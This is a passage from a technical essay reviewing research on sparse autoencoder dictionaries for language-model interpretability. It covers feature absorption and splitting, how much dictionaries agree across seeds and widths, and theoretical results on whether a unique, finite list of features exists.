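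The researchers then moved from 768 entries to 12,288 through a series of dictionaries, each time inserting the novel entries and then swapping in the finer ones. Both changes improved the reconstruction on average. Insertions raised the number of active entries, and swaps usually lowered it. The gains from insertion are good evidence that the smaller dictionaries' errors came partly from missing information and not only from coarse entries. They don't show that every dictionary must be incomplete, because a series in which each dictionary lacks something the next one has can still end with a complete one.

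### Taking "Einstein" apart

Some of the finer entries were close to several entries in the narrower dictionary. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A narrow dictionary might have three entries for colours and three for shapes, so describing a blue square takes two entries. A wider dictionary might have nine entries, one for each coloured shape, so the same description takes only one. The wider dictionary is sparser, but its entries only combine colours and shapes that the narrow one already has.

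To find out whether real entries are combinations like this, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the entry directions of the first instead of on activations. The first was a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 entries. The meta-SAE learned 2,304 directions of its own and rebuilt each original direction from about four of them. It split the entry for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, plus a few others, including one for words that start with a capital E. It split the entry for "rugby" into sports, Ireland and words starting with "R".

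These pieces carry meaning. Leask and colleagues gave a language model the labels of an entry's pieces and asked which of five entries they came from. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 entries, where guessing would have given 20%. The pieces were also similar to the entries of an ordinary SAE about as wide as the meta-SAE, and replacing them with those entries made the meta-SAE only slightly worse. Many entries in a wide dictionary can therefore be split into parts that resemble entries from a narrower one.

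However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The unexplained 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. I therefore think the "Einstein" entry shares a good deal with simpler entries but isn't just their sum. Even a successful decomposition wouldn't show that the network itself processes the parts separately.

### Changing only the random seed

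Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs of the same width. This ruled out the possibility that the SAEs disagreed only in their level of detail, as dictionaries of different widths might. The SAEs had the same settings and saw the same data in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights, was different.

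Two SAEs can contain the same entries in a different order, so the researchers used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of entries with the highest average similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 131,000 entries, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their entries. Two with about 32,000 entries, trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller research model, shared 42%.

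The share of entries without a counterpart fell only slowly as more SAEs were compared. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical SAE's entries still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. SAEs overlapped more when trained longer and less when their dictionaries were wider.

Some of the unshared entries had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. Its partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. Anyone who trained only that other SAE would not have found an entry for the country names. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

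In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and counted how often an entry from one had a close match in the others. On average, an entry had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures suggest more overlap than Paulo and Belrose found, but the model, the layer and the matching rule were all different. More training didn't eliminate the unstable entries, which still made up about 8% of the total after 10 billion tokens.

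Removing the unstable entries did much less damage to the model than removing stable entries, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable entries also had labels that were more likely to mention fragments of words. Although their individual directions changed from seed to seed, together they covered much the same region of activation space, just as two pairs of axes at different angles can describe the same positions on a tabletop.

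Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Entries from these SAEs could still get high label scores, but few reappeared across seeds. A high label score is therefore weak evidence that an entry reflects something the model has learned, and it is useful to also check whether the entry reappears across seeds.

### Can training make dictionaries agree?

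Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have given up on agreement too early, and that the field should measure it routinely and choose training methods that improve it. Their measure pairs the entries of two dictionaries and averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs, so 1 means that the dictionaries are the same apart from order, sign and scale. On Pythia 160M, SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest strengths reached 0.80.

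This is an average over good and bad matches, so it doesn't mean that the dictionaries shared 80% of their entries. It is also close to a best case, since the researchers picked the settings that gave the most agreement. The average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequently active entries and 0.51 for the rarest, so agreement is weakest on the rare features that dictionaries tend to miss.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for optimism. Suppose that two dictionaries of the same width both rebuild the data perfectly with at most $k$ active entries, and that in each dictionary, two different combinations of $k$ entries never produce the same activation. Then, given sufficiently varied data, the dictionaries must be identical apart from order and scale. The number of examples in the theorem is

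$$n = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

where $m$ is the width. With 16,384 entries and 64 active at once, this comes to about $10^{363}$ examples. That number is enough to guarantee agreement, and far fewer may do in practice, but real SAEs don't meet the requirement of perfect reconstruction either. The theorem also compares only dictionaries of equal width, so it gives no reason to expect a narrow dictionary and a wide one to agree.

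The studies conflict over which kind of SAE gives the most agreement. Song and colleagues got the most from SAEs that keep the $k$ largest strengths, while Paulo and Belrose got more from SAEs that penalise the sum of the strengths. Gerasimov and colleagues also found the penalised kind very stable (under 1% of entries were unstable), but it explained less of the variance at a similar sparsity (83%, compared with 89%).

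Agreement between dictionaries isn't a sufficient goal, because two dictionaries that each list a layer's neurons would agree perfectly and explain nothing. Absorption could also persist in dictionaries that agree. If it lowers the loss, every SAE may learn the same entry, which fails to activate on the same inputs where it should.

### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

Other researchers have tried to remove the cause of absorption, which is that nothing in an ordinary SAE's training keeps a broad entry active once a narrower one can replace it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE that contains several dictionaries nested inside one another. Each dictionary, including the smallest, has to rebuild the activation by itself. If the smallest one contains "starts with S" but not "short", then "starts with S" has to be active on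 the word "short" for that dictionary to rebuild the activation well. In a toy model where narrow features always occur with a broad one, an ordinary SAE absorbed the broad feature and the nested SAE didn't.

The improvement carries over to Gemma 2 2B. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nested SAEs show much less absorption and splitting than other designs on standard tests, and that their performance holds steady or improves as they get wider. But it notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. In Song and colleagues' comparison, a nested design's features were less consistent across seeds than those of the best ordinary designs.

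*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives entries explicit parents. A child entry can be active only if its parent is, and during training the method moves inactive children to parents that need them. On GPT-2 Small, it reduced splitting and absorption from the level of an ordinary SAE to about that of the nested design, and it reconstructed the activations better than either.

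Cao and colleagues also show that a parent can be active whenever its child is, even though the two are unrelated. In one of their dictionaries, an entry for times and days was weakly active whenever an entry for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was. Their training method discourages such pairs but doesn't eliminate them, and it leaves many entries unused. A tree may also be the wrong structure, because it gives each child only one parent. Bricken and colleagues saw entries merge as well as split, and "lion" seems to belong under both animals and words starting with "L".

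### Does disagreement mean there is no list?

The SAEs that researchers have tested learn different dictionaries, so they can't all have found a unique list of features. Such a list could still exist, because SAEs' dictionaries also differ in experiments on artificial data, where the researchers wrote the list themselves.

Chanin and colleagues' toy layer had exactly four features, but an SAE of the right width still failed to identify them correctly. Gerasimov and colleagues built a 32-dimensional example with 100 features, 20 of which they placed in a single plane. Their SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but an entry for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing with another seed.

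Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 entries on data made from 80 features. The best-matching entries had an average similarity of 0.95 with the true features, so each dictionary contained nearly all of them. Yet the dictionaries' similarity with one another was only 0.77. When a dictionary has more entries than there are features, several entries can match the same feature well, and the random seed affects which ones appear. Dictionaries that are too small also disagree. With 80 entries for 800 features, the similarity was 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between dictionaries.

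This makes it hard to interpret Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider dictionaries overlap less. The wider dictionaries might be further from any real list of features, or they might have more entries than they need. A single dictionary can also have more entries than features for common subjects and too few entries for rare ones. When Song and colleagues made some groups of features more common than others, a group's share of the entries grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common got about 2.6 times as many entries.

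Artificial examples show that dictionaries of different sizes can disagree even when there is a definite list of features, but they can't show that a real network has such a list. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

A complete dictionary doesn't have to be unique either. In the two-number layer, one dictionary might have only the entries for "French" and "legal". Another might add a third entry along the diagonal for "French legal text", and rebuild $(3, 3.2)$ with 4.24 of that entry and 0.2 of "legal". Both can rebuild every activation in the layer exactly. If the labels also correctly describe what each entry does to the model's output, a reader could use either dictionary. The entries don't have to be indivisible either, since an accurate account of "Einstein" stays accurate even if someone can break it into parts.

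The choice between the two dictionaries does matter for explaining how the network works. If a later layer uses "French" and "legal" separately, the two-entry dictionary matches the network's own variables, while anyone using the other dictionary has to work out that "French legal text" affects both. If dictionaries had converged on the same entries as they got wider, researchers could also have taken that as a sign that the list was nearly finished and stopped adding entries. Because they didn't converge, researchers need another way to tell whether anything is missing.

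## Does feature splitting ever stop?

A wider dictionary might divide its entries because the network has that many features, or because the training loss favours narrow entries whatever the network contains. Two theoretical papers from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. In one, splitting continues until almost every activation has its own entry. In the other, wider dictionaries find more of a fixed list of features, starting with the most common. The papers disagree mostly because they treat sparsity differently.

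### What the standard penalty favours

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) analyses the standard loss, which penalises the sum of the strengths. The analysis leaves out the encoder and gives every activation the best possible strengths, so its results are about the loss, not a particular SAE design.

Suppose a text in the two-number layer has the activation $(3, 4)$, with 3 for French and 4 for legal. A dictionary with one entry along each axis rebuilds it exactly, with strengths that add up to 7. A third entry in the activation's own direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$, also rebuilds it exactly, but with a strength of only 5, the distance from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 4)$. Using it instead of the other two lowers the penalty from 7 to 5 and keeps the error at zero. The same step works for any activation that uses two entries with different directions, because a straight line to a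 point is shorter than a route with a bend. If the dictionary has enough room, the best solution therefore uses only one direction per activation.

Two activations can share an entry only if they lie on the same ray, a half-line that starts at the dictionary's constant offset. With the offset at zero, $(3, 4)$ can share an entry with $(6, 8)$ but not with $(4, 3)$. Real texts would mix French and legal content in many proportions, and each proportion gives a separate ray. So although the layer has two features, the best wide dictionary has roughly one entry for each proportion in the sample.

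Splitting stops early if the data lie along only a few rays. Dorrell trained a 30-entry dictionary on points arranged in a cross, and only four entries became active, one for each arm. But activations with hundreds or thousands of dimensions will rarely lie along so few rays. A dictionary with one entry per ray could need billions of entries for the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues recorded.

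Dorrell also derives a test for whether another entry would help. If the penalty is $2\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths, then no further entry lowers the loss once

$$\max_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2 \le \lambda$$

where $i$ runs over the activations. In words, no reconstruction error may be longer than $\lambda$. The errors aren't zero because the penalty always shrinks the strengths a little. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the best strength for the aligned entry is 4.5, which leaves an error of exactly 0.5 and passes the test. The best strengths for the two axis entries are 2.5 and 3.5. They leave an error of $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has length 0.71 and fails.

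Whenever an activation uses entries with two different directions, adding another entry would lower the loss. At an optimum, the error has a component of exactly $\lambda$ along the direction of each active entry, and it must be longer than $\lambda$ to have that component along two different directions. Practical dictionaries use many entries per token, so under this loss there is always another entry worth adding.

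### Why a broad entry can't stay beside a narrow one

The penalty also breaks up hierarchies in much narrower dictionaries. Suppose a dictionary has a "dog" entry and a "labrador" entry, and "labrador" is active only when "dog" is. Their directions are perpendicular, and on one text their strengths are 3 and 4, which sum to 7. If the "labrador" direction tilts slightly towards "dog", from $(0, 1)$ to the direction of $(0.1, 1)$, the "labrador" entry supplies 0.4 of the dog component. "Dog" can then drop from 3 to 2.6, while "labrador" rises only from 4 to about 4.02, so the sum falls to 6.62. Further tilting keeps lowering the sum until "dog" is inactive on this text and "labrador" has a strength of 5.

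The tilt has no cost elsewhere, because "labrador" is never active without "dog". If it sometimes were, the tilted entry would add an unwanted dog component to those reconstructions, and this could hold its direction in place. Dorrell turns the idea into a condition that any two entries must meet at an optimum. For a parent and a child whose directions are at an angle $\theta$, it amounts to

$$1 - \cos\theta \le \frac{\text{largest strength of the child while the parent is inactive}}{\text{average strength of the child over all inputs}}$$

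If the child is never active without the parent, the right-hand side is zero, so the cosine must be 1 and the two entries have the same direction. A real parent and child can't both remain in the dictionary, whatever the angle between their directions.

Chanin and colleagues had already shown that absorption lowers the loss. Dorrell's condition also covers splitting, since splitting and absorption both produce entries that don't overlap. A dictionary trained with this loss would therefore lack a clean "dog" entry even if the network had a general "dog" feature, so the missing entry is not evidence that the network lacks that feature.

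### Checking the conditions on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the conditions on an existing SAE with 24,576 entries, trained with the standard penalty on activations from one layer of GPT-2 Small as it processed web text. About 3,700 entries were active on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of the 14 million ordered pairs they form broke the condition. Including rarer entries raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and none of those broke it either.

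The condition did fail when he used the same dictionary on activations it wasn't trained for. It failed for 146 pairs on activations from four layers earlier and for 22 pairs on activations from two layers earlier. He found no violations on English Wikipedia, but he found some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one entry responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia, it is active so widely that it becomes the parent of an entry for words like "as". In English text, the entry for words like "as" is nearly always active without the foreign-word entry. Someone who relied on the label "foreign words in English text" would misread the dictionary on French input.

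These results support the claim that trained dictionaries represent hierarchy in the way the loss favours. But the test is fairly easy to pass, because a single token on which the child is active alone can be enough. It also can't show that real dictionaries would keep splitting until they had an entry for each ray, since nobody has trained one anywhere near that width.

### If an exact sparse code exists, it is unique

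Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the network instead of the loss. The same three researchers proved the capacity bounds for linear readout. Here they assume that the network has a finite list of $M$ feature directions and that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most $K$ of them:

$$f(x) = A z(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, the columns of $A$ are the directions, and $z(x)$ contains the strengths, which can't be negative. They also require the directions to be well separated, so that two different combinations of $K$ features never produce the same activation. They call these features atomic.

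Suppose that another dictionary also rebuilds every activation exactly, with $M'$ entries and at most $K'$ active at once. If the inputs are varied enough, the uniqueness theorem limits what this rival can look like:

- It can't be sparser. However many entries it has, $K' \ge K$.
- If $M' = M$ and $K' = K$, it contains the same features in a different order.
- If it has fewer entries, so that $M' < M$, it sometimes needs at least twice as many active at once: $K' \ge 2K$.

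The last result is easiest to see when $K = 1$. If a layer has three features and only one is active at a time, a dictionary with two entries has to build the third direction out of the other two, so it needs two active entries instead of one. For almost every choice of directions, a shorter dictionary needs far more than twice as many active entries. Peng and colleagues prove a bound under which leaving out a tenth of the features in a 4,096-dimensional layer would require more than 400 active entries.

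The conflict with Dorrell comes from the first result. His wide dictionary uses one entry per activation, and the theorem rules out such a dictionary at any width if $K$ is 2 or more.

### How both results can hold

The definition of "varied enough" resolves much of the conflict. For every set of $K$ features, the strengths that occur across inputs must not fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. When $K$ is 2, each input's strengths give a point in a plane, and these points must not all lie on finitely many lines through zero. A finite sample never meets this condition, because we can draw a line from zero through each point. Dorrell's wide dictionary is this collection of lines, so it fails on new texts, like a lookup table.

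So no finite sample meets the theorem's requirement when $K$ is at least 2. The set of all texts up to some maximum length doesn't meet it either, because that set is also finite. The requirement is an idealisation, but a reasonable one if the possible texts cover the range of strengths densely.

The requirement that directions be well separated also excludes Dorrell's dictionary. Peng and colleagues measure separation with a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and their definition implies that no two entries can have a cosine similarity above $1 - \gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the limit is 0.75. A dictionary with an entry for every ray would contain huge numbers of nearly parallel entries, so it wouldn't meet their definition.

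The training objective is the most important difference in practice. Peng and colleagues allow at most $K$ active entries and minimise only the reconstruction error. The activation $(3, 4)$ illustrates the effect.

| Training rule | Two axis entries | One aligned entry |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise the sum of strengths | no error, penalty 7 | no error, penalty 5 |
| Allow two active entries, no penalty | no error | no error |
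| Allow one active entry, no penalty | squared error 9 | no error |

Under the middle rule, the aligned entry gains nothing and takes up a place in the dictionary. The axis entries work for every proportion of French and legal content, so they are a better use of limited width. If the researcher sets the limit too low, as in the last row, the dictionary needs entries for combinations again. The penalty has a similar effect because it always favours a smaller sum, which in a wide dictionary means fewer active entries. The loss therefore causes endless splitting. The stable features in Peng and colleagues' theory depend on allowing about the right number of active entries, which nobody knows for a real network.

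Peng and colleagues' guarantee that trained dictionaries find the true features applies only to dictionaries with fewer entries than the true list. In a wider dictionary, the true features alone already give zero reconstruction error, and so does a dictionary that also includes combinations of them. The paper gives reasons to expect a growing dictionary to find real features, but it doesn't prove that the dictionary would stop splitting after finding them all.

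### Which features a narrow dictionary finds

The guarantee, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, depends on how common each feature is. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and number the features from most to least common. A dictionary with $m$ entries has room for the first $m$. The tail mass is the total frequency of the rest:

$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

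The dictionary recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. In words, a feature gets its own entry if it is common enough compared with everything that doesn't fit. "Recovers" means that one entry has almost the same direction as the feature and is active on almost the same inputs. The training data must also separate the features, so that any two of them sometimes occur apart, and the dictionary's error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

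Peng and colleagues explain the idea with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. With a very small vocabulary, this person might invent the word "sidewalktree". But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" don't make descriptions longer, and they cover more situations, so they are a better choice for a person with a limited vocabulary.

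The guarantee is numerically weak. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of the width, so a million entries would give about a thousand guaranteed features even with $C = 1$. If frequencies follow Zipf's law, as Templeton and colleagues suspected, the guarantee nearly vanishes. With 12 million entries and a billion features, the tail mass would be about 4.4 times the frequency of the most common feature, so not even that feature would qualify. $C$ also isn't close to 1, since the constants in the proof multiply to more than $10^{23}$ for $K = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

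Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features in their simulations. The theorem is better evidence for the order in which dictionaries learn features than for how many they learn.

### What persists as the dictionary widens

The theory can be tested, because if small dictionaries find the most common features, larger ones should find them too. Peng and colleagues checked this on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so that a search engine, for instance, can compare texts quickly. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on about 90 million such vectors. These SAEs keep only the $k$ largest strengths and have no penalty on the sum of the strengths.

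An entry counted as persistent if every wider dictionary had a match for it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 70% of entries in the 4,096-entry dictionaries were persistent. The table gives the results for three widths, along with the share of entries with a match in a second SAE of the same width but a different random seed.

| Width | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched with a new seed, Gemini |
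|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

This is much more stability than we would expect if widening a dictionary replaced all its broad entries. At 32,768 entries, widening the Gemini dictionary loses only slightly more entries than changing the random seed does, so much of the loss at that width may come from randomness in training rather than splitting.

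Wider dictionaries also kept about as many broad entries as narrow dictionaries did, and added a longer tail of specific ones. Peng and colleagues compared this with k-means, which sorts each text into exactly one group. All the groups became smaller as their number increased. K-means resembles Dorrell's wide limit, where each activation also uses only one entry.

Dictionaries trained on different data also shared entries. Peng and colleagues trained 16,384-entry SAEs on five mixtures of text, and any two SAEs for the same model had between 26% and 59% of their entries in common. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds perpendicular directions of high variance, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero. The SAE figures may partly reflect shared data, because one mixture contained all the text in the other four and some of those four overlapped, but the older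 method was applied to the same mixtures.

These tests don't establish that an exact sparse code exists. The theory predicts persistent entries, but they might have other causes, such as common patterns in text that any sparse method would pick up whether or not the network uses them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a reader could see the strength of the uniqueness theorem as a reason to doubt its starting assumption. The tests also used vectors that each summarise a whole text. These may be simpler than the activations inside a model that generates text, where each layer also holds whatever later layers need for their calculations. Peng and colleagues suggest testing those activations next.

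### Broad entries that come back

Peng and colleagues extend the recovery principle to families of one parent and two children, where the parent is active whenever either child is. For such a family, they predict that the broad entry should disappear at middle dictionary widths and return at larger ones. Suppose the parent is "pet" and the children are "dog" and "cat". With room for only one entry, the dictionary learns a blend that is active on all pets. With two entries, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no entry covers pets in general. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

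They found this pattern for words beginning with "a" in the Gemini dictionaries. At width 512, the best entry for the letter was active on 96% of words beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". At width 2,048, separate entries for "ab" and "ap" appeared, and the best "a" entry was active on only 24% and 34% of these words. At width 131,072, the best "a" entry was active on 95% and 93%, and the narrower entries were still present. On labelled sets of word prefixes, cities and species, average recovery was best at one of the two largest widths for both broad and narrow categories.

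The parent may have come back because the widest SAEs were allowed more active entries, not because they were wider. The main SAEs allowed 32 active entries at the smaller widths and 128 at the two largest. When Peng and colleagues also allowed 128 at the smaller widths, the drop in the middle disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active entries, which agrees with the example of the activation $(3, 4)$. A researcher who only widens a dictionary might therefore never get the broad entries back.

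They apply the same reasoning to the cluster of entries around the Golden Gate Bridge in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. On their theory, each of these entries contains the same San Francisco component because the penalty was too high for that component to have its own entry. A dictionary with enough active entries should separate it out. In the Gemini dictionaries, the typical similarity between entries for different "a" prefixes fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072, although the number of entries allowed to be active also doubled between those widths.

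The two papers also report different numbers of hierarchies. Dorrell found no strict parent–child relationship among 77 million pairs in the GPT-2 dictionary, which used the penalty. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs in the widest Gemini dictionary, trained without the penalty. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns. The comparison is loose because the models and the criteria for a pair differed, but the result is in the direction both theories predict.

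Even where a dictionary recovers a whole family, the theorem guarantees only when each entry is active, not its direction. Take "dog" with strength 3 and "labrador" with strength 4, along perpendicular axes. The same activation is also 7 times the "dog" direction plus 4 times the direction $(-1, 1)$, which is "labrador" minus "dog":

$$3\,(1, 0) + 4\,(0, 1) = 7\,(1, 0) + 4\,(-1, 1)$$

Both versions have two active entries, and each entry is active on the same texts in both. But turning up the second version's "labrador" entry would push the network away from "dog". So a label could predict perfectly when an entry is active and still be wrong about what the entry does.

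### Does the number of features level off?

Another way to look for an end to splitting is to count the features in use and see whether the count stops rising. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a count that doesn't treat all entries equally. They add up each entry's strengths over many inputs and divide by the total for the whole dictionary, which gives the entry's share of the activity, $p_i$. The effective number of features is then

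$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the shares. Ten equally active entries give a count of 10, and if each of them splits into two equally active halves, the count doubles to 20. Endless splitting of the busiest entries would therefore show up as a count that keeps rising with width.

Bereska and colleagues report that the count converges as the dictionary grows, provided the penalty that controls sparsity is set suitably. In small models whose features were known in advance, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true count. This is some evidence that splitting can slow even in SAEs that penalise the sum of the strengths, at widths far below Dorrell's limit. But this result, like those of Peng and colleagues, depends on choosing the sparsity well.

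A plateau in this count would also be very weak evidence about rare features. Suppose that ten equally active entries account for 99% of a dictionary's activity, and that 1,000 rare entries share the remaining 1%. The count is about 11, compared with 10 without the rare entries. Persistence across widths is similarly uninformative about rare features, because persistent entries tend to be common. In the dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 entries, a randomly chosen persistent entry was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time. The evidence for a stable list is therefore stronger for features that even a fairly narrow dictionary would find than for the rare ones that wider dictionaries are supposed to add.

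## Can a finite list cover unboundedly many combinations?

Many rare things are combinations of common ones. A model can write about a furry purple giraffe even if it has never seen a text about one. A dictionary could have an entry for every combination, but then there would always be more entries to add. Or it could have entries only for the parts and leave the reader to combine them.

### Parts or wholes

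Smith makes this point with the coloured shapes that Leask and colleagues also use. Listing three colours and three shapes separately takes six entries, while listing every combination takes nine. The difference grows quickly with more attributes and values. For ten attributes with ten possible values each, listing the values separately takes 100 entries and listing every combination takes ten billion, about 300 times the size of the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

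A penalty on the sum of the strengths favours the longer list, just as it favoured a single entry for French legal text. If an object has ten attributes, each with strength 1 along its own perpendicular direction, a single entry for that exact combination lowers the sum from 10 to $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.16. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a "red triangle" entry, which an SAE may learn in place of "red" and "triangle" if the two often occur together.

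Limited width favours entries for parts over entries for combinations. A dictionary for a language model has to cover thousands of subjects, so it can't devote ten billion entries to one of them. Each combination would also be too rare to reliably get its own entry. If all ten billion were equally common, then by Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb a dictionary would need roughly ten billion working entries to have an even chance of including any particular one. So we should expect real dictionaries to contain both parts and common combinations.

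Smith compares the longer list to the way numbers are named in Borges's story "Funes the Memorious". Funes remembers everything but can't form abstractions. He gives each number its own name, such as "Olimar" or "the Whale", and doesn't understand when the narrator tells him that this is the opposite of a number system.

A dictionary whose entries stand for whole objects can be accurate on every case in the sample and still fail on a new one. Interpretability researchers have debated a thought experiment about a network that draws animals. Its early layers turn a request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its later layers draw whatever those numbers describe. An SAE trained on the later layers might learn entries for "giraffe" and "elephant", which would rebuild the activations for the animals in its training data very well. But if someone set the fifty numbers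 to describe a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if nobody had asked it for a unicorn before. Someone could predict this from the fifty attributes but not from the list of animals.

### Adding a rule to the list

The decimal system also suggests an answer to the objection. Ten digits and the rule of place value are enough to write every whole number. Similarly, a finite list cannot cover unboundedly many combinations by itself, but it can if it comes with a grammar, meaning rules for how its items combine.

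In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) uses "composition" to mean that a neural network represents objects by combining independent features. His hope of explaining networks one feature at a time depends on composition. Adding directions together is one rule for combining features. A dictionary of 1,000 entries, with any ten active at a time, can give about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ different descriptions.

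Olah also points out that $m$ on/off neurons can represent only $m$ features if those features can occur in any combination. If instead only one item is ever present, the same neurons can give each of $2^m$ items its own pattern, although later layers then need a nonlinear step to recognise an item. With four colours and four shapes, a network needs 16 neurons to give each coloured shape its own neuron, 8 to give each colour and each shape its own, and 4 to number the coloured shapes in binary.

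In the 4-neuron version, a linear probe can't read off most colours and shapes, and the network can't represent anything in between two items, such as a square with slightly rounded corners. Networks can compromise because most features are absent from most inputs. But the more features a layer has to combine at once, the fewer it can store, as in the capacity estimates of Garg and colleagues. So one activation can combine only a limited number of features. A longer description has to be spread over the activations of several tokens, and no dictionary entry for a single activation covers all of it.

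### Which colour belongs to which shape?

Addition is enough for one object, but not for two. A red circle with a blue square has the same four features as a blue circle with a red square:

$$(\text{red} + \text{circle}) + (\text{blue} + \text{square}) = (\text{blue} + \text{circle}) + (\text{red} + \text{square})$$

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. A dictionary with separate entries for the duck, the capybara and perching gives both scenes the same description. A network that only added up these features couldn't distinguish the scenes either. Language models do distinguish them in text, at least in simple cases, so they must represent how the features are related as well as which ones are present. Researchers call this binding.

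The nine-entry dictionary of coloured shapes doesn't have this problem, since "red circle" and "blue square" can both be active. Olah mentions another advantage. When each coloured shape has its own neuron, a neuron in the next layer can respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. It can't do this by adding up separate features for colours and shapes. To see why, suppose that the neuron gives each feature a weight $w$ and responds when the total exceeds a threshold $t$. It would need

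$$w_{\text{black}} + w_{\text{circle}} > t, \qquad w_{\text{white}} + w_{\text{triangle}} > t$$

$$w_{\text{black}} + w_{\text{triangle}} < t, \qquad w_{\text{white}} + w_{\text{circle}} < t$$

The first line implies that the four weights add up to more than $2t$, and the second implies that they add up to less than $2t$, so no weights work.

Representing some combinations directly may therefore be useful to a network. A dictionary entry for "black circle" could be an artefact of the sparsity penalty, or it could match a variable that the network uses. A linear probe can't always distinguish these cases. Olah notes that a probe for "red" would succeed on a network with one neuron per coloured shape and no separate feature for red, because the probe could add up the neurons for all the red shapes.

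### What the grammar might look like

Wattenberg and Viégas survey the ways in which a network could bind features together, and ask what a dictionary would make of each. The simplest is to give each object a slot. Let $x$ be the sum of the first object's features and $y$ the sum of the second's. Instead of $x + y$, the network stores

$$r = x + Ay$$

where $A$ is a fixed matrix that moves the second object's features to new directions. The red circle with the blue square is now $v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{circle}} + Av_{\text{blue}} + Av_{\text{square}}$, which differs from the activation for the other scene. If $A$ is random, the new directions are nearly perpendicular to the old ones, so later layers can read each slot separately.

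An SAE trained on these activations would probably learn two entries for each feature, one per slot. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. The dictionary could still be complete, but its labels would have to distinguish "red, first object" from "red, second object". A reader would also want to know that the same matrix connects every pair, because half the dictionary can then be derived from the other half.

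Echo features could be confusing in practice. If a layer adds information about the previous token to each token's activation in this way, toxic content has two directions, $v_{\text{tox}}$ for the current token and $Av_{\text{tox}}$ for the previous one. Their dictionary entries might both be labelled "toxic content". At the end of a prompt, where the current token is often a harmless function word, the entry for the previous token could be the better predictor of a toxic reply. But if later layers rely more on the current token's toxicity, removing that entry's contribution would do little to prevent a toxic reply. Wattenberg and Viégas offer this as a hypothetical explanation for reports that the best direction for predicting a behaviour often isn't the best one for controlling it.

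A network could also store nested structures, such as the grammar of a sentence, with two matrices:

$$r_{\text{parent}} = M_1 c_1 + M_2 c_2$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ represent the two branches below a point in the tree, and the network applies the same formula at every level. Two matrices are enough for a tree of any depth, but every feature has a different direction at each position in the tree, so the number of dictionary entries doubles with each level.

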